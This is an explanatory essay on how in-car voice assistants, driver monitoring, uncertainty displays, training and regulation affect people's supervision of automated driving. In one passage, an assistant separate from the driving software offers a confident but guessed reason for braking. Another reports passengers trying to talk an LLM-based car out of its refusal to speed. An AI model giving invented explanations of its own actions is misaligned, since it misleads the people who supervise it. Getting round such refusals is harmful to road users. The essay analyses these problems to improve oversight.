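A driver who has stopped watching the road can still ask a talking assistant what the car is doing, but the program that answers is usually separate from the one that steers and brakes. Hardin, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, argues that this separation could lead people to believe an assistant that lacks information about why the car acted as it did. His position paper proposes research but reports no experiment. The relevant studies mostly measured trust and preferences, and only one recorded how people monitored the driving.

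### Answering, passing on and altering

Several carmakers already sell cars with a character on board. NIO has NOMI, MINI has Spike, and Mercedes-Benz has the MBUX Virtual Assistant, which the company described as "human-like" when announcing it in 2024. According to Hardin, these assistants mostly handle infotainment (the car's media and information functions) rather than driving, though he expects that to change soon.

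*Towards Informed Autonomy Design* (Zepf, Stampf and colleagues, 2026), whose first author works at Mercedes-Benz, gives a similar account: carmakers' assistants typically wait for a request and mainly perform simple tasks. Commercial assistants that take the initiative still mostly make suggestions.

An assistant could have three kinds of power over the driving, and it's easy to confuse them in conversation. Suppose the car has stopped behind the stationary van again:

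- Answering. The person asks "Why have we stopped?" and the assistant gives a reason. This changes what the person believes and nothing else.
- Passing on a request. The person asks "Can we go round it?" and the assistant sends the request to the driving system, which can refuse.
- Altering the driving. What the person says changes how the car drives, for example by making it accept a smaller gap in the oncoming traffic.

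An assistant with only the first power can still talk as though it had all three. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* points out that a sentence such as "I will yield" commits the vehicle to an action. If the assistant has no link to the brakes, its statement doesn't ensure that the car will yield. A Level 2 driver who believes it may wait for the car to slow down when they should be braking.

People do talk to assistants about the road when they can. In their simulator study, Bond and colleagues sorted 251 remarks that drivers made to the ChatGPT-based agent. Sixty-three, about a quarter, concerned traffic, navigation or the current driving situation, where a wrong answer could affect someone's driving. Another 98 were general questions about anything from driving rules to the weather, and only ten asked the agent to do something, such as play music or control part of the vehicle. These drivers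 were steering for themselves, so they had no automated driving decisions to question.

### "Why did you brake?"

Hardin starts by pointing out that designers present many research agents as the car itself, and people can ask them what the car plans to do or why it did something. In most of the research, however, the agent is a separate program that may not have access to the driving system's reasons or confidence level. Nobody tells the people in the car this, so they may credit the agent with knowledge it lacks, come to depend on it, and feel betrayed if they find out.

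The seriousness of the gap depends on how the agent connects to the driving system, and Hardin describes three degrees of connection. Suppose a car brakes sharply because its driving software has mistaken a bin bag at the kerb for a child. A traffic light further ahead has just turned amber. The driver asks, "Why did you brake?"

- Outside observer. The agent can see the road and the car's speed but receives nothing from the driving software. It notices the amber light and answers, "I slowed down for the traffic light." Hardin compares this to a remark from another passenger, except that the agent speaks with the authority of the car. He gives Wayve's Lingo-1, from 2023, as a real system that explained driving from the outside, although it had no human-like character.
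- Access to some internal signals. The driving software might share an attention map, which shows the parts of the camera image that most influenced its decision. The agent can then answer, "I reacted to something by the kerb." That is correct, but the map doesn't show what the software took the object for or how sure it was. Hardin says that researchers have demonstrated this approach only with text or spoken explanations, not with a human-like agent.
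- Part of the driving model. The agent belongs to the model that drives, so it could in principle answer, "I mistook a bag for a child." Hardin thinks this design is the most likely to describe the driving accurately. Even so, someone would have to check that the model's words match its actions, and *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* cites work on monitoring whether a model's stated reasoning is consistent with the path it plans.

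The answer about the traffic light does the most harm to supervision because it is plausible. It fits the scene, so the driver has no reason to ask again and misses the chance to learn that this car brakes for rubbish. "Something by the kerb" is vaguer, but it gets the driver to look in the right place. Participants in the study by Kaufman and colleagues became less willing to rely on a car after hearing wrong explanations, but those errors were easy to see.

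An outside observer can still be useful. A human passenger has no access to the driver's thoughts but can point out a cyclist the driver has missed, and a separate program with its own view of the road could do the same for a driving system. But when the program says "I braked because", it claims to know a reason it can only guess. It could honestly say, "There was an amber light ahead when the car braked."

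The claim about users is the weakest part of the argument. Hardin acknowledges that nobody has studied how people react when they understand the gap, or whether they discover it for themselves. He partly blames the usual research method, in which a hidden experimenter plays the agent. The experimenter knows what the simulated car will do, so the agent can always give the right reason. Scripted agents such as Iris have the same advantage, because the researchers write both the course and the agent's lines.

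Hardin proposes an experiment with agents at all three degrees of connection to the driving system. During the drive, the researchers would tell only some participants how closely the agent was connected. He would measure trust, perceived risk and related feelings before and after. That would test whether people feel misled, but researchers would also have to record glances and interventions to find out whether people question the driving less.

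### The claim about over-reliance

Hardin gives no figures for his claim that human-like agents increase drivers' over-reliance on automated features. His only source is Ban and Jeon's review, *In-Vehicle Virtual Agents*. According to its abstract, designers use human-likeness to increase trust, engagement and interaction, which are not the same as over-reliance.

Evidence of over-reliance would have to show people leaving the car in control, or failing to check it, in situations it couldn't handle. Experiments on talking agents have rarely included such situations. The best support comes from Hock and colleagues, whose drivers kept the automation on for longer when a voice advised it, but they were driving in thick fog, where keeping it on was safer. Hardin's claim is plausible, but it needs better evidence than a single citation to a review.

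### One voice or two

If a single voice makes separate programs seem like one, an obvious remedy is to give each program its own voice. Torggler, Edwards and Wintersberger tested this in "Beyond the Halo" (2022). ADAPT, an Irish research centre, gives the example of one voice for the automated driving system and another for infotainment in its summary, *New Research Investigates Multi-Agent Speech Systems for Autonomous Driving* (2022). The researchers hoped separate voices would help people decide how far to trust each program.

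Hardin reports that splitting the agent made no significant difference to trust. A later article by Wintersberger adds that participants supervised a Level 2 car while reading and talking with the agents. The researchers used trust questionnaires and also recorded how people monitored the car and how they drove, so the experiment is relevant to questioning as well as trust. None of these measures confirmed that separate agents helped people match their trust to each system.

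Hardin concludes that separating the agents probably won't be enough by itself. But Wintersberger's results suggest another explanation, that the participants didn't need the help. Earlier studies had suggested that drivers struggle to tell a car's subsystems apart, but these participants distinguished them well and based their overall trust mainly on how they thought the car drove. If people already judge the driving separately from the music, adding a second voice won't help them much.

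That is somewhat reassuring about a charming infotainment assistant, since its charm apparently didn't make people trust the driving. It is less reassuring about an assistant that answers "Why did you brake?", because someone can know that the music player doesn't steer and still assume that the voice explaining the braking knows the reason. Giving that voice its own name wouldn't connect it to the driving software, and might make its answers more convincing.

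The agents in this experiment were voices without faces or bodies. *Embodied Conversational Agent Teams for Trust Calibration in Automated Vehicles* (Premstaller, Kotsios and Wintersberger, 2023) tested teams of embodied agents in comic strips. One team followed the hierarchy of a company and the other was a spaceship crew. The company team seemed to help people calibrate their trust compared with a single agent, while the crew did not. The comic strips concerned everyday interactions and nobody was supervising a car, so the result justifies testing the company design in a simulator, but not yet building it.

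*Human-Aware Agentic Driving* raises a related possibility, that when one assistant both gives advice and drives, good advice could make users more confident in the driving. Someone whose assistant always finds the best route might also trust it at a difficult junction. The paper presents this as something to investigate, not an established effect, and suggests varying the quality of the advice and the driving separately. Wintersberger's findings are some evidence against it, but the participants used a prototype for a short time, whereas an owner might take an assistant's advice every day for years.

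### Speech as proof that the car has noticed

In *When 2Talk*, Hamid, Li and Liang (2026) tested whether an in-car agent should announce everything that happens. Forty-one people aged 19 to 30 wore virtual-reality headsets and rode as passengers in a simulated Level 4 car. In some parts of the ride they watched the road, and in others they did a counting task or watched videos on a phone.

On one set of rides, a recorded voice announced all six planned events as they happened. On the other, the voice was selective. It announced an approaching emergency vehicle at once but waited 20 seconds before mentioning a later arrival time or a blocked drop-off point. It said nothing about a pedestrian or roadworks that the passenger was already watching, or about a slight slowdown during a video. After each event, passengers gave ratings from 1 to 7:

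| Rating | Voice at every event | Selective voice | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication was appropriate | 4.50 | 5.09 | .019 |
| Communication was interrupting | 3.71 | 2.14 | < .001 |
| Trust in the decision to speak or stay silent | 4.95 | 4.96 | .959 |
| Communication was useful | 4.51 | 3.71 | < .001 |

The selective voice interrupted people much less and did not change their trust, but the trust question was about the decision to communicate, not the driving. Answers to three broader questions about confidence, reliability and trustworthiness, asked after each set of rides, also did not differ significantly.

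Small differences in these ratings call for some caution. Both versions announced the emergency vehicle in the same words at the same moment, yet passengers rated the selective version slightly more interrupting (2.46 vs. 1.90, p = .036), perhaps because a voice is more noticeable when it has been quiet.

The passengers' comments are more relevant to Hardin's argument than the ratings. Some passengers were glad of the silence when they could see the event. Others used speech to check on the car. One said that the announcement of the emergency vehicle "confirms that the car noticed the event too", and another said that silence removed evidence that the system had detected it. People who distrusted automated cars before the experiment were the least satisfied with the selective voice. The correlation between initial trust and finding the selective voice's communication more appropriate was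 .79, which is very strong for a questionnaire result.

In the experiment, these passengers were right to treat the voice as confirmation, because one controller ran the events, the car's responses and the recordings. In a real car whose assistant is separate from the driving software, "There's an ambulance behind us" confirms only that the assistant has detected the ambulance, and the driving software may not have. A Level 2 driver who hears the announcement and goes back to a message hasn't checked whether the driving software detected it too.

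Hamid and colleagues also measured passengers' pupils during periods when they were watching the road. Pupils widened more during the pedestrian and roadworks events when the voice was silent. The researchers take this as a sign that people still responded to events without narration. The widening could also reflect uncertainty about whether the car would stop, and it doesn't show that anyone was judging the driving. The study did not directly measure whether passengers questioned the driving, since they had no controls to use and the voice was a set of recordings that could not have answered their questions.

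### How much people would let an assistant do

Zepf and colleagues asked 126 licensed drivers, nearly all of them in Germany, how independently a car's system should perform 14 functions. The scale ran from 0 to 4:

- 0: the user does it without help.
- 1: the system makes suggestions and the user does it.
- 2: the system does it after the user approves.
- 3: the system does it unless the user objects.
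- 4: the system does it by itself.

| Function | Average preference |
|---|---|
| Give a weather update | 2.77 |
| Adapt the cabin lighting | 2.48 |
| Change the driving mode | 1.73 |
| Control navigation | 1.72 |
| Choose a parking space | 1.71 |
| Overtake the vehicle ahead | 1.48 |
| Change the song | 1.11 |
| Start driving | 1.07 |
| Start a film | 0.53 |

On average, people wanted an assistant to suggest overtaking or ask permission, rather than go ahead unless they objected. These are stated preferences, not evidence of trust or questioning. Danger alone doesn't explain them, because people wanted the assistant to have less independence in choosing a song than in overtaking. Many drivers may want to choose their own music however good the assistant is at it. Still, across all the functions, people who wanted the assistant to have more independence in a function tended to see less safety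 risk in it.

The step from 2 to 3 on this scale makes a large difference to supervision. If the driver is looking at a phone, a car that needs approval to pass the van waits behind it, whereas a car that goes ahead unless the driver objects pulls out with nobody checking the decision. Even when the car needs approval, a driver who has approved fifty sensible overtakes may approve the next one without checking the oncoming lane.

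No single setting would suit everyone. Differences between functions accounted for only 20% of the variation in preferences, and general differences between people for another 20%. The remaining 60% came from individual views about particular functions and from noise. The survey named the functions without describing a situation, so one person may have pictured overtaking a tractor on an empty road while another pictured overtaking a lorry in the rain.

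### Questioning a car with no steering wheel

A robotaxi passenger cannot take over, so a conversation may be their only way to question the driving. Robotaxis already carry passengers. Hamid and colleagues cite an analysis of 7.14 million miles that one ride-hailing service drove without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles.

*Human-Aware Agentic Driving* distinguishes three roles for a person in an automated car: saying where and how they want to travel, discussing the ride with the agent, and standing ready to drive. A robotaxi passenger has only the first two, so passengers who never question the driving are not neglecting a duty.

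Passengers in such a car can easily ask why it did something, but the answer may be a guess from a program that doesn't control the driving. A complaint about the driving can make a difference during the trip only if it reaches the driving system. A request to stop must also reach that system, which then has to find a safe place to pull in. An assistant that can talk fluently about the traffic but can't pass on "Please stop" gives passengers a false idea of how much say they have.

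Speech is also slow. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 28 metres in the two seconds it takes to say "Stop, there's a cyclist", before any software starts interpreting the words. Spoken objections work better for problems that last, such as ten minutes behind a parked van or a drop-off on the wrong side of a busy road.

Giving the assistant more influence would give passengers' questions more weight, but passengers can be wrong. Hardin sees a benefit in letting passengers choose exactly where in front of a building to get out, but he worries that if a passenger complains that the car is too careful, the agent might make it cut off other traffic. A 2024 study by Stampf and others, described in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, suggests that his worry is plausible. Passengers negotiated with an automated car through a large language model, and some tried to get round its refusal to speed, even though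 ratings of the system were favourable.

Those passengers were challenging the car's decisions, and the road would have been less safe if they had succeeded. It therefore makes sense for a robotaxi to treat requests differently depending on what the passenger wants. Stopping early usually delays the passenger by a few minutes, so the driving system can agree to it freely and choose a safe place. It can refuse to go faster, however persuasively the passenger argues.

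## Ways to keep the human supervisor checking

A Level 2 driver can brake, whereas a robotaxi passenger has to ask the car to stop. To brake in time, the driver has to be watching, notice the mistake and decide that the car won't correct it. Carmakers can encourage this by monitoring drivers, displaying the system's confidence, training people or changing what the car's agent says. There is some evidence that monitoring and confidence displays change what drivers do, while studies of training have mostly measured what people know.

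### Cameras and steering-wheel sensors

Steering-wheel sensors detect a hand's touch or the slight turning force it applies. Cabin cameras estimate where the driver's eyes or head are pointing. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which sets approval rules for Level 2 systems, requires cars to monitor both hands and gaze.

The regulation also limits how long the car may wait before it acts. Above 10 km/h, the original version allows these maximum delays for a driver who keeps looking away:

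| Time since the driver looked away | What the car must have done |
|---|---|
| 5 s | Told the driver to look at the road |
| 8 s | Repeated the message more forcefully, with sound or vibration |
| 13 s | Told the driver to take control immediately |
| 18 s | Begun to bring itself to a safe stop |

Monitoring with these limits is more likely to interrupt a dangerous habit early than to prevent a crash the last time a driver looks away. Before the crash in Tempe, the operator looked down for about five seconds, so a first alert at the five-second limit would have come just as she looked up, too late to make much difference. But when she looked down for 26.5 seconds on the previous lap, the car would have begun to stop. She also looked down 23 times in the last three minutes, and the regulation requires carmakers to respond to repeated short glances, though it lets them choose how.

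Many systems monitor drivers poorly. IIHS rated the safeguards of 14 Level 2 systems on cars from the 2021 to 2024 model years, and found one acceptable, two marginal and eleven poor. On driver monitoring alone, none was rated good and eight were rated poor. General Motors' Super Cruise scored "good" for its attention reminders but "poor" for monitoring, so a car can have well-designed alerts without reliably detecting when the driver needs them. The ratings apply to particular versions, including Tesla software from 2023, and assess the car's design rather than drivers' responses to it.

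Drivers respond to reminders, but not always by paying more attention. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* mentions two studies in which people didn't always watch the road despite monitoring and reminders. In a 2024 IIHS study of 14 people using Tesla's Autopilot, drivers learned to answer the first reminder quickly, so fewer reminders escalated, but they also spent more time looking away or with their hands off the wheel around the time of the reminders.

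IIHS found that drivers take a more active role when the car lets them steer a little without switching the automation off. This design is a promising alternative to alerts because drivers keep practising small corrections. However, people who like to stay involved may choose such cars, so the design may not cause all of the difference.

On 16 November 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved an update to Tesla Assisted Driving that warns inattentive drivers earlier and requires hands on the wheel above 130 km/h, according to Playtech's *Tesla îți cere mâinile pe volan peste 130 km/h în Europa*. A driver who looks away during a manoeuvre can now receive a full violation immediately. UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring* contrasts this stricter monitoring with the United States, where Tesla has relaxed its reminders.

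RDW tested the update on a track and on public roads and reported no negative consequences, but the news reports give no figures for drivers' attention. The update also makes the effect of the October name change harder to study. RDW says the new name will appear on the car's display, where existing owners will see it. But the car also now records violations differently, so a change in the number of violations wouldn't isolate the name's effect.

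Even perfect gaze tracking cannot show whether a driver facing a parked van has thought about what is coming the other way. Regulation No. 171 acknowledges that monitoring systems cannot directly assess "cognitive disengagement", meaning that the driver's mind is elsewhere. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door to risky* (2026), from a European road-safety campaign group, makes the same objection to relying on gaze. The drivers who crashed while looking at a stationary car on a test track would have passed any eyes-on-road check.

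### Showing how confident the car is

A display of the car's uncertainty shows drivers when checking is most worthwhile. In *Presenting system uncertainty in automotive UIs for supporting trust calibration in autonomous driving* (2013), Helldin, Falkman and colleagues had 59 people use a simulated automated car. Those who could see a display of how well the car could currently drive itself took control faster when needed than those who couldn't, although they had spent more time looking away from the road. They also trusted the car less.

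This is a good result for a Level 3 car, whose driver may look away and needs to know when to take over. It is more worrying at Level 2. A driver who reads messages until the display shows low confidence is relying on the car to detect its own mistakes, and will miss any that it makes while the display shows high confidence.

In *Automation transparency* (2019), Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues displayed uncertainty as a stylised heartbeat with a number while people in a driving simulator worked on a visual search task. Drivers adjusted where they looked as the uncertainty changed, and they took over more safely in critical situations. But the display increased their workload and made them worse at the search task. Together, the two experiments provide fairly good evidence that showing uncertainty changes behaviour, at least on short drives, but they don't show whether drivers still look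 at the display after a month.

Such a display also needs useful information to show. In the seconds before the Uber crash, the car's software changed its classification of the pedestrian several times, which a display could have shown as uncertainty. An audible warning at the first change might have given the operator a few more seconds. But software that repeatedly reclassifies a pedestrian probably does the same with plastic bags and shadows, and people come to ignore an alarm that is usually false. Designers would have to test the warning on ordinary trips as well as dangerous ones.

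### Whether training lasts

A balanced introduction tells drivers what the system does, what it cannot do and what remains their job. *Consumer Driving Automation System Education* (2020), a Virginia Tech study, tested 36 people who had read an owner's manual, some of whom had also watched videos. They gained a basic understanding but were less sure about details such as warnings and appropriate use. The study measured what they learned and retained, but not how they supervised a car.

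Knowledge of the driver's role may last longer than knowledge of the system's limits. After half an hour on an easy motorway, even the group with the cautious DriveAssist training had become overconfident about how the car would handle curves. With each uneventful trip, the warnings may seem more exaggerated. In the month-long field trial with Volvo's Pilot Assist, drivers became more disengaged as they gained experience, though that study did not compare types of training. No experiment described here shows that balanced instruction still improves monitoring after months of trouble-free driving.

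The effects of training might last longer if it included failures. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people manage a simulated industrial process with an automated adviser. People who had experienced rare failures during training checked the adviser's recommendations more thoroughly, though this did not eliminate complacency. A carmaker could show drivers failures in a simulator or interactive videos, since staging them on public roads would be dangerous. Repeating the exercise every few months might counteract the effect of trips that go well, but researchers would need to test that.

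Training materials usually warn people against misuse. In *User-Centered Communication of Automated Driving to Promote Road Safety*, Elisabeth Shi of Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute argues that this can backfire, because research on social norms suggests that hearing how many people do something can make it seem acceptable. She would instead tell people what to do, using three roles: a driver at Levels 1 and 2, a user ready to take over at Level 3, and a passenger at Levels 4 and 5. Her argument is reasonable, but it draws on behaviour such as texting at the wheel, and she did not test it on people supervising automated cars.

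A later experiment supports part of her approach. Czupi and Shi (2025), in *Supporting Users’ Understanding of Driving Automation Systems*, showed videos of dashboard displays for seven systems to 37 of the institute's employees. One group saw marketing-style names such as "Ultimate Pilot". The other saw descriptive names such as "Automated Mode" and, for most systems, a reminder of the driver's job, such as "Please supervise and correct".

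| Measure | Marketing-style names | Descriptive names and reminders | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct about their role | 50% | 73% | < .001 |
| Correct about who does the driving | 53% | 68% | .017 |
| Correct about how they could behave | 51% | 68% | .011 |
| Correct about permitted activities, such as napping | 44% | 53% | .186 |
| Put all the names in order of automation | 0 of 18 | 6 of 19 | .020 |

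The benefit seemed greatest for the hands-free Level 2 system, where people can easily assume that taking their hands off the wheel means they are no longer responsible for the driving. But the groups did not differ significantly in how well they knew which activities, such as napping or watching a film, were allowed while the car drove. The experiment also changed the names and added the reminders at the same time, so it can't show which of them helped. None of the participants drove, and people who see the same reminder hundreds of times may stop reading it.

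### What an agent could say

The same problem affects spoken reminders, but an agent can at least vary what it says. Researchers have tested plain speech and prompts about the road, though not with a car that made unannounced driving errors.

- Plain speech. At Virginia Tech, drivers knew more about their surroundings when the agent gave short factual messages than when it spoke conversationally. They also found the plain agents commanding and took over less smoothly. A designer might therefore use short messages with a more polite tone, though that experiment did not test the combination.
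- Prompts to look outside. The assistant in Nottingham and Zoe on the test track both got people to look around more, though perhaps only by keeping them awake.
- Disclosure of limits. Hardin has proposed telling people how closely an agent is connected to the driving software, but has not run the experiment.

In the closest test of disclosing uncertainty, *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from an AI search tool. When the tool expressed uncertainty in the first person, people agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers. The impersonal version, "It's not clear, but...", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. Because the human-like phrase made people more cautious, ensuring that a car's agent expresses uncertainty when the driving system is uncertain may be more useful than removing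 every human-like feature.

When the car has to pull out around a parked van, an agent could say, "I can't see the oncoming lane. Please check it." The driver would then know what is uncertain and where to look. The message helps only if it comes from the software deciding whether to pull out. The driver may also take silence at the next van to mean that the lane is clear, so a fair test would include times when the agent fails to warn. Researchers should compare the spoken prompt with the same words on a screen to separate the effect of the voice from that of the information.

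### The rules for cars

Regulation No. 171 recognises the main problem with supervision, which is that the better the system, the more likely drivers are to trust it and supervise it less over time. It requires carmakers to have strategies against overreliance, but they demonstrate this by meeting the regulation's own rules on information, monitoring and warnings. A carmaker can therefore satisfy that requirement if its car issues the right alerts on time, without showing that drivers notice more errors.

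The regulation also bars carmakers from describing a system in ways that would mislead consumers about its capabilities, limits or level of automation. Its introduction adds that marketing should avoid terms that national authorities have found misleading. This leaves much of the judgement to individual countries, which helps explain why Tesla could win Dutch approval under a name that Germany later opposed. The rule would be hard to use against a personal name such as Iris, because the name doesn't explicitly describe what the system can do.

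The UN has been allowing cars to do more on their own. The original UN rules required drivers to command or confirm each manoeuvre, such as a lane change. GlobalAutoRegs (2024), a database of vehicle rules, lists an adopted amendment that lets the system start manoeuvres itself and skip some requests to hold the wheel. According to ETSC, a UN working party endorsed rules in January 2026 that let cars overtake without the driver's confirmation, either with hands off the wheel on motorways or with hands on the wheel on all types of road. GlobalAutoRegs reports that Norway welcomed the improvements to driver monitoring but warned that the changes could bring assistance systems too close to automated driving.

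With this change, the driver can object to the car's decision but no longer has to approve it. The original regulation already required the car to give notice of such a manoeuvre, where possible at least three seconds ahead. It also barred cars from starting a manoeuvre while they detected that the driver was disengaged. These rules help protect against phone use, but a driver who is looking ahead while thinking about something else would pass the check. At 130 km/h, the car covers about 108 metres in the three seconds that driver has to notice and object.

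ETSC wrote in *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) that the functions of Tesla's system appeared to exceed even the forthcoming version of the regulation.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

More generally, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They should also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output.

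Knowing about automation bias is unlikely to be enough, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that instructions don't prevent it. The power to override or stop a system is more useful, but only if people notice when to use it. Article 14 has no equivalent of the five-second limit on looking away, so the makers and users of each system have to work out what effective oversight involves.

Article 14 of the AI Act does not apply directly to type-approved cars. Article 2 exempts high-risk AI from most of the Act when it is part of a product covered by certain older EU laws, including those on vehicle type approval. The European Commission must instead take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new vehicle rules. A community post on Futurium, a discussion site run by the Commission, treats lane changes made without the driver's confirmation as a test case for human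 oversight of AI. The comparison is helpful, but a driver could not use Article 14 to challenge Tesla's design.

For systems that the Act does cover, the duties now begin later than planned. They start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

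### People who supervise other AI systems

Reviewing an AI system's advice on job applicants is similar to supervising a Level 2 car, because the system is usually right and the person has to catch its mistakes. But recent experiments on chatbots don't support a simple rule that people check a system less when it is more human-like.

Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, asked 410 people what mental capacities they thought a chatbot had. The participants then made decisions, which they could revise after seeing the chatbot's advice. People who thought it more intelligent took more of its advice, while those who attributed more feelings to it took less, if anything. The researchers did not vary how human-like the chatbot was, so these beliefs may not have caused the difference. But the study measured behaviour,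 and its result fits the suggestion from the Iris experiment that apparent competence matters more than apparent feelings.

In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes on Engagement and Trust Globally* (2025), Schimmelpfennig, Díaz and colleagues varied a chatbot's design in experiments with 3,500 people in ten countries. Human-like design made the chatbot seem more human but did not consistently increase engagement or trust, and its effects varied between countries. In the chatbot study by Cohn and colleagues, a voice raised perceived accuracy, but that doesn't show that people checked the answers less.

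Three differences limit how far findings about cars apply to this kind of work:

- Time to react. A driver may have two seconds to correct a car, whereas a recruiter can take an hour over a rejected application. Slow thinking is possible in the second case, though a recruiter with 200 applications to review before lunch may not get the chance.
- Feedback on errors. A driver soon finds out if the car misses a red light. A recruiter may never learn that a rejected applicant would have been excellent. Overtrust in the recruitment system could therefore last much longer, because no near miss interrupts it.
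- Power to intervene. A Level 2 driver can override the car with one foot. A recruiter may need a manager's permission or a written justification to overrule the system, which makes agreeing with it the easy choice. Software that sends emails or changes files by itself can also finish the task before its supervisor has read the plan.

Cameras that track a driver's gaze make little sense in an office, because someone can stare at a recommendation without evaluating it. Training with known failures transfers better to office work. An employer could mix cases with known errors into the reviewer's work, as some airports do by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. This measures whether people catch mistakes and gives them feedback that the job lacks. Showing the system's confidence could also help, if that confidence is a good guide to its accuracy.

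### When more questioning makes things worse

All of these measures make sense only if a more watchful human improves the outcome. If the machine is the better driver, distrust can lead to deaths, because people may drive themselves instead of using it, or overrule it when it is right.

Kusano and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* that Waymo's driverless taxis had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers on comparable roads. Waymo produced the study, and few serious crashes had occurred, so the exact figure is uncertain. But if the reduction is anywhere near that size, someone who avoids the taxi out of general suspicion and drives home instead is taking a greater risk.

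The case is weaker for Level 2. CNA's *Tesla's supervised self-driving software gets Dutch okay, first in Europe* reports that RDW said "proper use" of Tesla's system makes a positive contribution to road safety, but IIHS says there is no evidence that partial automation makes driving safer. Tesla's figures are also disputed. NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* reports that Reuters alleged Tesla had overstated its safety data, and that RDW denied being misled and said it had also tested the system independently. Even if the supervised system is safer than a human driving alone, that would not justify supervising less, because some of the safety comes from the supervisor.

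Overriding the car can still do harm. In the simulator drive by Hock and colleagues, almost everyone in the silent car overruled its correct decision to wait and overtook in the thickest fog. A persuasive voice got some of the other participants to wait.

A rough calculation shows when unnecessary braking outweighs the benefits of intervening. In the 2026 study by Tang and colleagues, people supervising at Level 2 distinguished hazards from harmless situations about as well as someone who brakes for 66% of hazards and 34% of harmless situations. Suppose drivers braked at these rates in 1,000 doubtful situations, and the car was wrong in ten of them. They would brake correctly about seven times and unnecessarily about 337 times, or roughly 50 unnecessary brakings for each useful one. Braking would then do more harm than good if the average unnecessary braking caused more than about a fiftieth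 of the harm that a useful one prevented.

The balance therefore depends on how often the car is wrong, how well people can tell, and how much harm an unnecessary intervention does. Gentle braking on an empty street delays the trip by a few seconds, but hard braking in front of a lorry can cause a crash.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments in which people worked with AI systems. The combination tended to outperform either alone when the human was better than the AI, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. People who cannot tell which AI recommendations are wrong can reduce accuracy by rejecting more recommendations.

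A Level 2 driver still needs to watch the road. Checking it takes almost no effort, and a driver who has been watching can better judge whether to brake. Drivers can also question the car's decision to pull out more readily than its decision to wait. If the car starts to pull out around a parked van and the driver isn't sure that the lane is clear, braking gently usually causes only a delay. Overruling the car when it waits behind the van saves a few minutes at most and may put it in front of a cyclist.
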